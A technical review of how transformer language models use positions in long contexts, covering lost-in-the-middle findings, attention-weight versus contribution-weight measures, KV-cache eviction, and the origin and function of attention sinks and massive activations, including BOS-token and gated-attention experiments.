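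Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested reasoning rather than lookup. They put a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of a long prompt and filled the rest with other material. When the filler was 64,000 tokens of other maths problems with worked solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, solved 100% at the end and 68% in the middle, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 did about equally well in both places. But when the filler was unanswered problems, all four newer models did 16 to 56 percentage points worse in the middle than at the end.

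With ordinary prose as filler, MiMo-v2-Flash did as well in the middle of the prompt as at the end, even at 64,000 tokens, so the poor results in the middle do not show that these models cannot read it. When the target problem was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. The models often seem to have solved the wrong problem, and Zhang and colleagues accept that competition from the filler problems may explain much of what they measured. Position still mattered, since the same filler did little harm when the target came last, but its main effect may have been on which problem the model answered. Zhang and colleagues did not test the beginning of the prompt, so their results cannot show a full U-shape.

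Training can also change how accuracy varies with position. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B through further training on long texts. At first the model had the most trouble with facts 30–80% of the way through a text, but this weakness shrank substantially as training went on. *LongCrafter* (2026) trained two smaller models to find evidence in long documents, after which they retrieved it almost perfectly from any of five positions among 20 documents. Versions trained on other data got worse as the evidence moved later, with accuracy falling to 40% in one case, which is the opposite of a recency bias.

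Comparisons between architectures give some support to the idea that the causal mask favours the beginning of a text. *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model whose positions can attend in both directions. The model found every answer in texts up to twice its training length. In longer texts, accuracy declined with distance from the response, and the beginning had no advantage. *Mixing Matters* (2026) compared several architectures on sets of ten documents and found that all did better when the evidence was near the end, but only some did better when it was near the beginning. However, changing the layout of the prompt could alter the effect of position as much as changing the type of model, and models like these differ in much more than their masks.

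Herasimchyk and colleagues leave open whether their U-shaped influence profiles cause the failures in question answering. An influence profile shows how much the tokens at each position affect predictions on average, and most predictions don't depend on any particular distant fact. A model could therefore give tokens in the middle little influence on average and still find a fact there when a question requires it.

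### Does attention show which positions matter?

Another way to measure unevenness is to remove many tokens at once, starting with the ones that seem most or least important. The result depends on how we rank them. Attention weights are the obvious choice, but they ignore what the values contain. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, proposed a measure that takes account of this:

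$$c_{ti} = a_{ti}\,\frac{\lVert v_i \rVert}{\lVert o_t \rVert}\,\cos(o_t, v_i)$$

Here $a_{ti}$ is the attention weight from position $t$ to position $i$, $v_i$ is the value vector from $i$ after the head's final multiplication, and $o_t$ is the combined output at $t$. The cosine is 1 if the value points in the same direction as the output, 0 if it is at right angles and −1 if it points the opposite way. The contribution weights add up to one, and a token with a negative weight reduces the size of the output. In the earlier example of a head with attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of 0, 1 and 2, the contribution weights are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the position with the most attention contributes nothing.

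Cunningham and Cirone ranked the tokens in each layer by contribution weight or by raw attention, then set the value vectors of the top or bottom fraction to zero and let the effects carry through to later layers. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as the model assigns lower probabilities to the actual next tokens. If a ranking is good, perplexity should rise quickly when the top tokens are removed and slowly when the bottom ones are. On a set of maths problems, contribution weights did better than raw attention in both tests, in all four models and at every removal rate. Llama-3.1-8B also kept its normal accuracy on several question-answering tests at higher removal rates when tokens were ranked by contribution weight.

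These comparisons exempted attention sinks. When Cunningham and Cirone also allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens that received the most attention made the models collapse immediately. They think the attention ranking is wrong to place sinks so high, because sinks carry little meaning. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 71% of the attention on average but had a contribution weight of only 14%. Yet if importance means the damage done by removal, the attention ranking was right to place sinks at the top. By that standard, contribution weights can rank sinks too low. Qwen3-8B has several sinks, most of the measures ranked some of them as unimportant, and the model deteriorated early when the tokens ranked least important were removed first.

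Attention is thus a rough guide to causal importance, and its accuracy depends on which positions we include. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights explained 45% of the variation in contribution weights among tokens after the first, but only 5.5% when the first token was included. Contribution weights only predict the effect of removal, and they are computed partly from attention weights, so the 45% probably overstates how well attention tracks causal importance.

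### How many positions can a model do without?

The removal tests do not measure how many positions a model could lose entirely. Each layer has its own ranking, so a token whose value is zeroed in one layer may remain in the next, and its residual stream continues through every layer.

KV-cache eviction comes closer. The cache grows with every token, so some systems save memory by deleting the keys and values at positions predicted to be unnecessary for later tokens. (Methods for very long streams of text often keep the first few tokens as well as the recent ones.) If the model still works, later tokens did not have to attend to the deleted positions directly. But positions still in the cache may already contain information from the deleted ones, as happened with the outdated records in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

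A stricter test hides the earlier text from the start. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Short-Context Dominance* with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using news, stories, government reports and meeting transcripts. They masked everything except the last 32 tokens, then lengthened the visible stretch until the model confidently predicted the right next token. In 75–80% of cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough, even when the text before the prediction was 6,000 to 7,000 tokens long and 96 tokens made up less than 2% of it.

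Vakilian and colleagues counted only predictions that the model got right, with a clear lead over the second choice, when it had the full text. Such predictions may be easier than average. The team also tried requiring the whole set of next-token probabilities to stay close to those from the full text. With a strict threshold, the lengths of text needed were spread much more evenly, and some predictions needed nearly all of the text, mostly in the shorter samples.

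The 96-token figure doesn't justify permanently discarding the other 98% of positions, because every token is among the last 96 for a while. The remaining 20–25% of predictions need something from further back, and a system that evicts positions must guess in advance which ones will be needed. Deleting the middle because models use it poorly would also be a mistake. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that "the middle being hard to use does not mean it is unused", and that removing it destroys the answer whenever the answer is there.

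### When is an uneven profile evidence of a special role?

Influence can vary gradually across positions without any position having a special role. In the three-token example, repeated averaging produced a U-shape even though every position followed the same rule. In a long text with such a profile, tokens 100 and 101 have almost the same influence, and either could do what the other does. Recency and primacy of this kind are differences in the amount of influence. The final-layer peak at the last position is different, because the model computes its prediction only there.

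A smooth average profile doesn't rule out positions with special roles, because averaging over texts flattens peaks that fall in different places. Averaging by index can reveal a role tied to a fixed position or to one end of the text, but it hides one tied to punctuation or to the subject of a sentence. The structural theory's good fit doesn't rule out such roles either, because moving a little influence from a comma to the word beside it would barely change the distance between two profiles.

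The recency gradient therefore works best as a baseline. Deleting the information at a full stop near the end of a prompt may do more damage than deleting it at an average word simply because the full stop is recent. It is fairer to compare the full stop with ordinary words about as far from the end, across many texts in which the full stop falls in different places.

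## How does the first position come to differ from the rest?

In most trained transformers, later positions attend to the first position far more than its content warrants. The first position starts to differ from the rest because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. A few early layers then amplify this modest difference into a very large one, which most attention heads learn to detect.

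### The discovery of attention sinks

Researchers came across the effect while trying to run language models on endless streams of text with only the most recent tokens in the KV cache. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. With only the last 1,024 tokens in the cache, perplexity was 5,158, so the predictions were almost worthless. Perplexity fell to 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens and the last 1,020.

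The opening words of a book can hardly help with a sentence tens of thousands of tokens later, and their meaning turned out not to matter. When line breaks replaced the four original tokens, perplexity was 5.60. Xiao and colleagues named such positions attention sinks. They think sinks exist because a head's attention weights must add up to one, even when no token is relevant. In their account, the earliest tokens receive the excess weight because every later token can attend to them. Deleting or masking these tokens increases the weights on all the remaining ones.

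Removing the first tokens raised Falcon-7B's perplexity only from about 12 to 18, but it raised MPT-7B's from 15 to 460. In Llama-2-7B, restoring just the first token lowered perplexity from 3,360 to 11.88, and restoring the first four lowered it to 9.59, so the first token accounted for almost all of the improvement. The StreamingLLM method keeps four initial tokens plus a window of recent ones. It stayed stable over 4 million tokens, though the model can't use the tokens deleted in between.

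To compare models, researchers need a number for how widespread a sink is. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, take the average attention that position $k$ receives from itself and later positions in each head, and count the heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\bar{a}_k^{(\ell,h)} = \frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{t=k}^{T-1} a_{tk}^{(\ell,h)}, \qquad \text{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\big[\bar{a}_k^{(\ell,h)} > \epsilon\big]$$

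Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $L$ the number of layers and $H$ the number of heads in each layer. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The exact threshold $\epsilon$ is a matter of convenience; Gu and colleagues set it to 0.3 and usually set $T$ to 64. If every position spread its attention evenly, the first position's average over 64 tokens would be about 0.07, well below the threshold. Llama-3-8B had a sink rate of 99% on ordinary text and 91% on random strings of tokens.

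### A position that averages nothing

At every position except the first, attention mixes value vectors from several tokens. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, use a simple model to estimate how much this mixing shrinks the result. They treat each value vector as having length 1 and consisting of two parts:

$$v_i = \alpha u + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\; s_i$$

The direction $u$ is common to all the value vectors, and $s_i$ is a random direction, at right angles to $u$, that belongs to token $i$ alone. The dot product of a value vector with itself is 1, and the dot product of two different ones is $\alpha^2$ on average. If a head gives token $i$ the weight $p_i$, its output is $c = \sum_i p_i v_i$, and the expected squared length is

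$$\mathbb{E}\lVert c\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i^2 + \alpha^2\sum_{i\neq j} p_i p_j\Big] = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i^2\Big]$$

The second step works because the weights add up to one, so the products of different weights add up to $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$. Averaging preserves the part that the value vectors share, but their individual parts largely cancel because they point in different directions.

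At the first position, the only attention weight is 1, so the expected squared length is 1, the largest possible. Suppose $\alpha^2$ is 0.45 and the position at index 64 attends equally to all 65 tokens up to and including itself. The sum of squared weights there is 1/65, so the expected squared length is $0.45 + 0.55/65 \approx 0.46$ and the length is about 0.68.

Peng and colleagues measured the lengths after the first attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with no BOS token. They found 0.87 at index 0, 0.82 at index 1, 0.66 at index 8 and 0.59 at index 64. The length at index 64 is 0.68 times the length at index 0, which matches the formula because we chose 0.45 to fit it. The values in between are therefore a better test. With equal weights, the formula predicts 0.85 of the first position's length at index 1 and 0.71 at index 8, and the measured fractions are 0.94 and 0.76. A slower decline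 makes sense because real attention is uneven, and uneven weights cancel less.

Peng and colleagues regard this difference in length as the signal that later layers detect. The difference looks too small to be the only signal. In Llama-3.2-1B the length is 1.04 at index 0 and 1.03 at index 1, yet only index 0 normally becomes a sink. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, describe the same lack of averaging as a difference in variance. When they fed random tokens to Llama-2-7B, the attention output varied much more between texts at the first position than at later ones. In the formula, the first position differs because it keeps the part belonging to its own token in full.

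### How the feed-forward layers amplify the difference

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described "massive activations", numbers in the residual stream that can be 100,000 times larger than others. In Llama-2-7B, these appeared in two fixed channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a different team, Sun and colleagues, traced where the massive activations enter and leave the residual stream. They count the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer as separate blocks, so Llama-2-7B has 64. Its extreme values appear at block 4, the feed-forward part of the second layer, and disappear at block 62. In Qwen3-8B, they appear at block 14 of 72, and blocks 70 and 72 remove them. The early "step-up" blocks write huge values into a few channels, and the late "step-down" blocks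 cancel them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. The blocks in between add amounts hundreds of times smaller to those channels, so the residual stream carries the extreme values along with little change.

Much larger models follow the same pattern. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) traces the massive activations to the feed-forward part of the second of 32 layers in Llama-3-8B and the sixth of 126 in Llama-3.1-405B.

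The feed-forward part can produce such a jump because, in most current models, it multiplies two transformed copies of the same vector:

$$\text{FFN}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big)$$

Here $h$ is the normalised vector at one position, the matrices $W$ hold learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The function $\text{SiLU}(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to almost nothing. If it changed nothing at all, each output channel would be a sum of products of pairs of entries in $h$. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B a single direction $s$ dominates this sum for the channels that spike, so that for channel $k$

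$$\text{FFN}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top h)^2$$

where $\lambda_k$ is an exceptionally large constant. They call this a directional quadratic amplifier. If one vector points ten times as strongly along $s$ as another, its output is a hundred times as large. The affected channels share almost the same $s$, which explains why they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. Sun and colleagues argue that the fixed matrix that attention applies at the first position turns almost any token towards $s$.

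Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute the approximation in this derivation that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged at the first token. If it did, SiLU's input and output would point the same way and have similar lengths. That was roughly true in only one of the six models they examined, Llama-2-7B, where the cosine similarity was 0.97. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it was 0.23. They prove that quadratic amplification still occurs without this approximation. When one input channel becomes very large, SiLU passes some of the internal units and shuts off the rest, so the feed-forward layer's output still grows with the square of its input.

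In each model, Mao and colleagues identified one input channel that sets off the spike. In an example from Llama-3.2-1B, this channel's value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four. A large value in this channel is enough to cause a spike. When the researchers fed the layer random vectors, massive activations appeared if the largest number was in this channel but not if it was in either of two others.

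It is less clear whether a large value is also necessary. Mao and colleagues overwrote the channel at the first token of ten ordinary sentences and measured the attention that this token received in the next layer, which was normally 89%. Setting the channel below −7.5 removed the massive activations and cut the share to about 46%. At any value from −2.5 upwards, a range that includes the values found at ordinary tokens, the share stayed near 89%. In these sentences, then, the massive activations did not require an unusually large value in the channel, so something else about the first token must also have been driving them.

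In Llama-2-7B, two of the groups (Li and colleagues, and Mao and colleagues) identified the same internal unit, number 7890 in the second layer's feed-forward network, as a main source of the massive activations.

The amplification can also happen later. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS token, the first token looked ordinary until layer 7. In that layer, the normalisation step before the feed-forward part enlarged the first token more than other tokens because its content lay in channels with large learned scaling factors. The feed-forward part then turned it into a massive activation.

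### From a huge vector to a fixed target

Massive activations don't reach the attention heads at full size, because each layer first normalises the vector at every position. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then applies learned scaling factors. If one of a vector's 4,096 entries is 1,000 and the rest are 1 or −1, the root mean square is about 15.7. Dividing by it reduces the large entry to about 64 and the others to about 0.06 in magnitude, before the scaling factors are applied. The same division would leave an ordinary vector, with every entry 1 or −1, unchanged.

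Normalisation shrinks most of the values at the first position to nearly zero before the next layer receives them, leaving a few channels whose values are almost the same in every text. A BOS token's vector is constant anyway, but the same thing happens with ordinary words. When Peng and colleagues removed the BOS token from Llama-3.1-8B's input, so that different words came first, the vectors at the first position still pointed in almost the same direction after two layers. Later tokens can therefore get information about the first word from its position in the earliest layers, but little in the middle layers.

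A nearly constant vector gives a nearly constant key in each head, and training can produce queries that match it. An attention score is the product of the query's length, the key's length and the cosine of the angle between them. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B the first position's key is shorter than average, but its cosine with the queries from other positions is high enough that it still gets the highest scores. Its value vector is short too, which fits Cunningham and Cirone's finding that the first token contributes much less to a head's output than one would expect from its share of attention.

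Sun and colleagues think a head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from all the others. They tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. With the total size of the heads held constant, a model with 512 heads of 8 dimensions each had a sink rate of 11%, and one with 32 heads of 128 dimensions each had a rate of 46%. The second model also predicted text somewhat better, so head size may not be the only reason for the difference.

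### Is it the token or the place?

To separate the effect of the BOS token from that of the first position, Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary token in the first position in turn. In Llama-2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens produced massive activations there, and the proportion was above 98% in all seven models they tested. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. The tokens that produced massive activations in the first position rarely did so in later positions.

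Peng and colleagues compared sink rates at index 0 with and without the BOS token. They also calculated the rate from the third layer onwards, because an average over the whole network can hide a change confined to the earliest layers.

| Model | All layers, with BOS | All layers, without BOS | From third layer, with BOS | From third layer, without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.69% | 89.40% | 95.39% | 95.35% |
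| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.14% | 89.78% | 96.71% | 96.69% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.32% | 79.49% | 91.53% | 90.85% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.45% | 1.87% | 87.91% | 1.92% |

In the Llama models, removing the BOS token weakens the attention sink only in the first two layers. By the third layer, the sink has formed again at whatever token comes first. In Mistral, the sink at index 0 almost disappears without BOS.

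Massive activations can appear even without a BOS token. In one such example, Oh and colleagues found them at the first full stop in Mistral-7B. When they put a BOS token at the start, the massive activations moved there from the full stop. When they put it after the full stop instead, both tokens had them. In Mistral, massive activations seem to depend on certain tokens rather than on the first position itself.

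Peng and colleagues attribute the difference between the Llama models and Mistral to training. The Llama models were trained with full attention, so every later token could attend to the first. They say Mistral was trained with sliding-window attention, in which each position can attend to only a fixed number of recent tokens. Because the first token soon falls outside that window, they suggest that Mistral never learned to build an attention sink from position and came to depend on the BOS embedding instead.

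They did not test this explanation, and it is incomplete. The BOS token leaves the sliding window at the same time as the first position, so the window alone doesn't explain why the model would learn to use one and not the other. When Gu and colleagues trained small models with sliding windows and tested them on text without a BOS token, a sink still formed at the first position of the text, provided the window was large enough. Mistral and Llama also differ in other ways, including their training data, and any of these differences could be responsible.

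GPT2-XL instead marks the start with a learned position vector. It has one for each index and adds it to the token embedding. Gu and colleagues swapped the vectors for the first and fifth positions, and on text that repeated a single token, the sink moved to the fifth position with the vector. The sink rate at the first position fell from 62% to 1%, and the rate at the fifth was 58%.

A sink at index 0 can depend on that position having no earlier tokens to attend to, on a particular token, or on a position signal, and a model may respond to more than one of these. Some Llama models seem to, because they still form the sink when the BOS token is missing, but when Ruscio and colleagues moved that token to index 8, the main sink moved with it.

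### Making a sink somewhere else

If the lack of averaging distinguishes the first position in Llama models, then stopping another position from averaging should turn it into a sink. Li and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B by blocking the token at index 10 from attending to any earlier token, while later tokens could still attend to everything before them. The blocked token became a new attention sink, and the same happened in Llama-3-8B. The experiment changed neither the token nor its index and involved no retraining, so attending only to itself is enough to make a token a sink in these models.

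In a second experiment they left the mask alone and edited the attention output at index 10. If $o$ is that output and $\mu$ is the average over many random texts and positions, they replaced $o$ with

$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu)$$

Multiplying only the token-specific part of the output by a large enough $\lambda$, while leaving the average part unchanged, turned the token into a sink. Multiplying the whole output by $\lambda$ did not, although it also makes the vector longer. This supports the idea that later layers respond to the token's own, unaveraged contribution rather than to the vector's length. But the edit was extreme. Li and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 30 in Llama-3-8B, whereas in the measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, the first position's output was only about one and a half times as long as the output at index 64. The masking experiment is better evidence about what normally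 happens, because it reproduces the first position's real situation.

The opposite test removes the effect of averaging by using a text that repeats a single token. The average of the value vectors then equals each of them, whatever the attention weights, so every position looks like the first. Gu and colleagues prove that, in models that don't add a position signal to the embeddings, the vectors at all positions in such a text are identical in every layer. All positions get massive activations, and attention spreads out among them. The sink rate at the first position was 0% in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. GPT2-XL, which does add a position signal, kept its sink.

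This also helps explain why, as Xiao and colleagues noted, a streaming model works well, though slowly, if it discards the whole cache at each step and recomputes it from the recent tokens alone. The oldest token in the window then has nothing before it, so it can presumably become a sink like any other first token. In a trimmed cache, the oldest remaining token still has the keys and values that the model computed when thousands of tokens preceded it.

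### What training contributes

The causal mask makes the first position different before any training, but an attention sink develops there only during training. In the small models that Gu and colleagues trained, the sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and it didn't form at all when the training data was too limited. Peng and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters with and without a BOS token. After 20 billion tokens of text, the sink rates were 36% with the BOS token and 10% without it. After 100 billion, they were 77% and 80%, so a constant first token helps the sink form sooner but isn't necessary.

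The mask gives the first position an advantage, but training data can move the sink to another position. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink rate was 14% at the second position and 2% at the first. When they put the same token second or third in every text, the sink formed at that position.

Sinks also do not require massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained one model with an extra normalisation step at the end of each block, which stops extreme values from building up. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the sink rate only fell from 46% to 45%. In another model, they replaced normalisation with a function that limits each channel separately. This model still used the first token as its sink, with a largest activation of 153 and a sink rate of 61%. Models therefore usually single out the first position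 through the amplifier in the early layers, but a model trained without it can do so in another way.

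## Does a model need its first position, or can something else do the job?

Some trained models fail badly without the token they learned to use as an attention sink, while others switch to a different token with little harm. Researchers have also trained models that have almost no sink and predict text as well as models that have one. So a particular model can depend on its first position even though transformers in general don't seem to need a sink.

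### What a sink might be for

A common view is that the sink lets an attention head do nothing when no token is relevant. The head can put most of its weight on a position with a very short value vector, so that it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes an example in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. One head attends strongly to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. The value vector is longest at the apostrophe and shortest at BOS, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and hardly any update otherwise.

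Barbero and colleagues think models need this ability to prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer mixes information from different positions, and in a deep model with a long text, repeated mixing can make the vectors at different positions nearly identical. They prove an upper limit on how much a small change at one position can affect the vector at another. The limit grows with the sum of the contributions from all routes between the two positions, where each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it. If a head puts 80% of its weight on the first position, at most 20% remains for any other, so a route through two such heads contributes at most 4%.

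Sun and colleagues separate the sink from the massive activations that usually accompany it. They compare the vector that massive activations produce to extra parameters of the model, because it is nearly the same in every text. They think the sink works as a gate that helps some heads attend mainly to nearby tokens.

Other researchers regard the sink as a by-product of softmax and normalisation, or as a carrier of information about the whole text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* mentions a study that interprets it as a staging area, where the model stores information for later use.

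Several of these accounts are compatible, so evidence for one often supports another. For example, a head that does nothing also mixes no information between tokens, and it needs a sink to do nothing because softmax makes its attention weights sum to one.

### What happens without the BOS token

Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens. When every training sequence began with BOS, leaving it out at test time raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 (perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900). The sink rate at the first position fell from 91% to 0.05%.

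Another model was trained on sequences that could begin with any token. Its loss was 2.70 on plain text and 2.69 with a BOS token added at the front, and its sink rate was 65% in both cases. The two models did equally well on the kind of input they were trained on, so the fixed BOS token gave the first model no advantage and only made it dependent on that token.

A third model had BOS at the start of each document, and its tokens could attend only within their own document. Without BOS, its sink rate fell from 83% to 50%, but its loss rose only from 2.67 to 2.68. The researchers cut the training text into fixed lengths, so some pieces presumably began partway through a document, which may have trained the model to work without BOS.

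Peng and colleagues also found little benefit from BOS in their models of about a billion parameters. After 100 billion training tokens, the model with BOS scored 59.1% and the model without it 59.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages.

They also removed BOS from released models and measured the loss on texts of up to 64 tokens. The loss rose from 2.66 to 2.79 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.22 to 3.32 in Llama-3.2-1B. Both models form a new sink at the first word, and part of the rise may come from that word losing most of its content when it becomes the sink.

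In Mistral-7B, the loss fell from 2.44 to 2.39, even though the sink at index 0 almost disappeared. Mistral doesn't need a sink there, but it may still have one at the first full stop, where Oh and colleagues found massive activations.

### Can a model lose the heads that attend to BOS?

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, disabled one attention head at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measured the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Accuracy stayed close to normal whenever the disabled head attended mostly to the first position. Disabling other heads had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy. The drops were clearest in Gemma, which has 272 heads, compared with 1,024 in Llama and 1,152 in Qwen.

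A model can work without a head that attends mostly to BOS and still need BOS itself. Suppose a head gives 95% of its weight to BOS, whose value is 0, and 5% to a word whose value is 1. The head outputs 0.05, so disabling it changes very little. But if we remove BOS, softmax gives the word all the weight and the output rises to 1, twenty times its normal value. Removing BOS would cause this kind of error in many heads at once.

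Heads that attend mostly to the first position can still contribute to a model's output. Sok and colleagues also removed many heads together, starting with those that attended most to the first position. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Qwen3-4B's average on eight multiple-choice tests barely changed, from 64.9% to 64.3%. But its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that require written solutions, fell from 86.1% to 31.7%. Gemma-3-4B's score on GSM8K fell from 39.2% to 26.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 49.1% to 44.5%.

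The researchers chose the heads by their attention patterns on MMLU questions, at the first step of the answer. A head that does nothing there might be active during a calculation, just as the apostrophe head would look useless in text without apostrophes. The maths results therefore fit the idea that many of these heads switch on only when needed. They also show that testing heads one at a time can make a group of them look more dispensable than it is.

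### Training models without a sink

If heads use the sink to do nothing, a model with another way to switch heads off should not need one. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by multiplying each head's output by a gate:

$$o'_t = \sigma(W_g h_t)\odot\sum_{i\le t}a_{ti}v_i$$

Here $h_t$ is the normalised vector at the current position, $W_g$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. When the gate is close to 0, the head adds almost nothing, whichever positions it attends to. Gates of this kind eliminated attention sinks in models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters, even after training on 3.5 trillion tokens.

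Sun and colleagues compared gates with other changes in their 7-billion-parameter models.

| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Output normalised, and input normalised only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Each channel limited separately instead of normalised | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate for each head, computed from the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
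| Gate for each channel, computed from the current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate for each channel, fixed after training | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Training loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The two changes to normalisation removed most of the massive activations but kept the sink. Counting the loss only at later positions made the largest activation ten times larger but cut the sink rate to 13%. Perplexity stayed within 0.1 of the baseline throughout. Models can therefore predict text equally well without massive activations or without a strong sink, and the gated models did so with very little of either.

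The sink almost disappeared, but only when the gates could control heads or channels separately and respond to the current vector. It remained in models with fixed gates, which can permanently weaken a head but can't switch it on and off as the text changes. It also remained, at a rate of 31%, when all the heads in a layer shared a single gate. These results are good evidence that the sink normally does the job of switching heads on and off.

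Strengthening the sink can help as much as removing it. Peng and colleagues' Force-sink Masking reserves a few channels of the residual stream for the first position and leaves the rest to the other positions. This makes the first position distinctive without massive activations. In models of about a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens at the lowest of three learning rates, the method raised the sink rate from 54% to 71% and the average score on five benchmarks from 52.26% to 54.60%. A gated model scored 54.55% with a sink rate of 0.5%.

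A third method left BOS's prediction of the first word out of the training loss, so that the vector at BOS could serve purely as a sink. This model scored 53.93%, although its sink rate was slightly lower than the baseline's. Peng and colleagues conclude that forming a sink early helps training. The gated model's results show that a sink isn't the only way to get this benefit. However, Peng and colleagues report that the gated model's advantage shrank with five times as much training data, while their own methods remained effective.

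None of this makes the sink safe to remove from an existing model. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) notes that adding gates requires training from scratch. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how much trained models depend on massive activations, using models that alternate full attention with a form that needs less computation and keeps a fixed-size summary. Deleting the four largest numbers at the input to each full-attention layer cut average accuracy by 21.9–63.6% of its normal level. A trained model may therefore need its massive activations even if a new model could be trained without them.

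### Does softmax make a sink unavoidable?

On some tasks it does. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) analyses tasks in which a model must output information from earlier tokens when it reaches a trigger, and nothing at other positions. A simplified case shows why these tasks require a sink. Suppose the value at BOS is zero, and the values at $n$ other tokens are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. If a head gives BOS the weight $a_0$, its expected squared output is

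$$\mathbb{E}[o^2]=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i^2\;\ge\;\frac{(1-a_0)^2}{n}$$

The inequality holds because the sum is smallest when the other tokens share the remaining weight equally. To keep the expected squared output below $\eta$ when the correct output is zero, the attention on BOS, $a_0$, must be at least $1-\sqrt{n\eta}$. With 100 tokens and an $\eta$ of 0.0001, this minimum is 90%.

The paper proves that a model with one softmax attention layer needs a sink at every position without a trigger, and that a model with several layers needs one in at least one place. It also constructs a model that solves the same task without a sink by using ReLU attention, in which all the weights can be zero at once.

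These results concern plain softmax attention, so they don't conflict with the success of gated models. They also don't show how often ordinary text requires a head to output nothing. In the simplified case, any token with a value of zero would work as well as BOS, so the argument explains why a model might need a sink, but not why it should be at the first position.

Softmax may not be the only cause of concentration on the first token. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Mamba, a state-space model that has no softmax attention. The concentration increased with depth and was strongest in the final layers. Mamba doesn't compute attention weights in the usual way, so researchers have to reconstruct them from how the model combines tokens. The finding doesn't show that Mamba uses the first token to do nothing.

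### Does the sink prevent over-mixing?

The gated models can't settle this, because a gate that switches off a head also stops it from mixing information. Barbero and colleagues tested the idea more directly by changing one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best". The change affected the vectors at other positions much more when the prompt had no BOS token. They expected this, but if Gemma had learned to depend on BOS, removing it could also have disrupted the model in other ways.

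They also predicted that larger models would have stronger sinks, because more layers and heads provide more routes for mixing. They found that 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B gave more than 80% of their attention to the first position, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

They also predicted that training on longer texts would strengthen the sink. In their small models, sinks hardly formed with training sequences of 128 tokens and were much more common with longer ones. Sun and colleagues found little effect in their larger models, where the sink rate was 42% with sequences of up to 256 tokens and 46% with sequences of up to 4,096.

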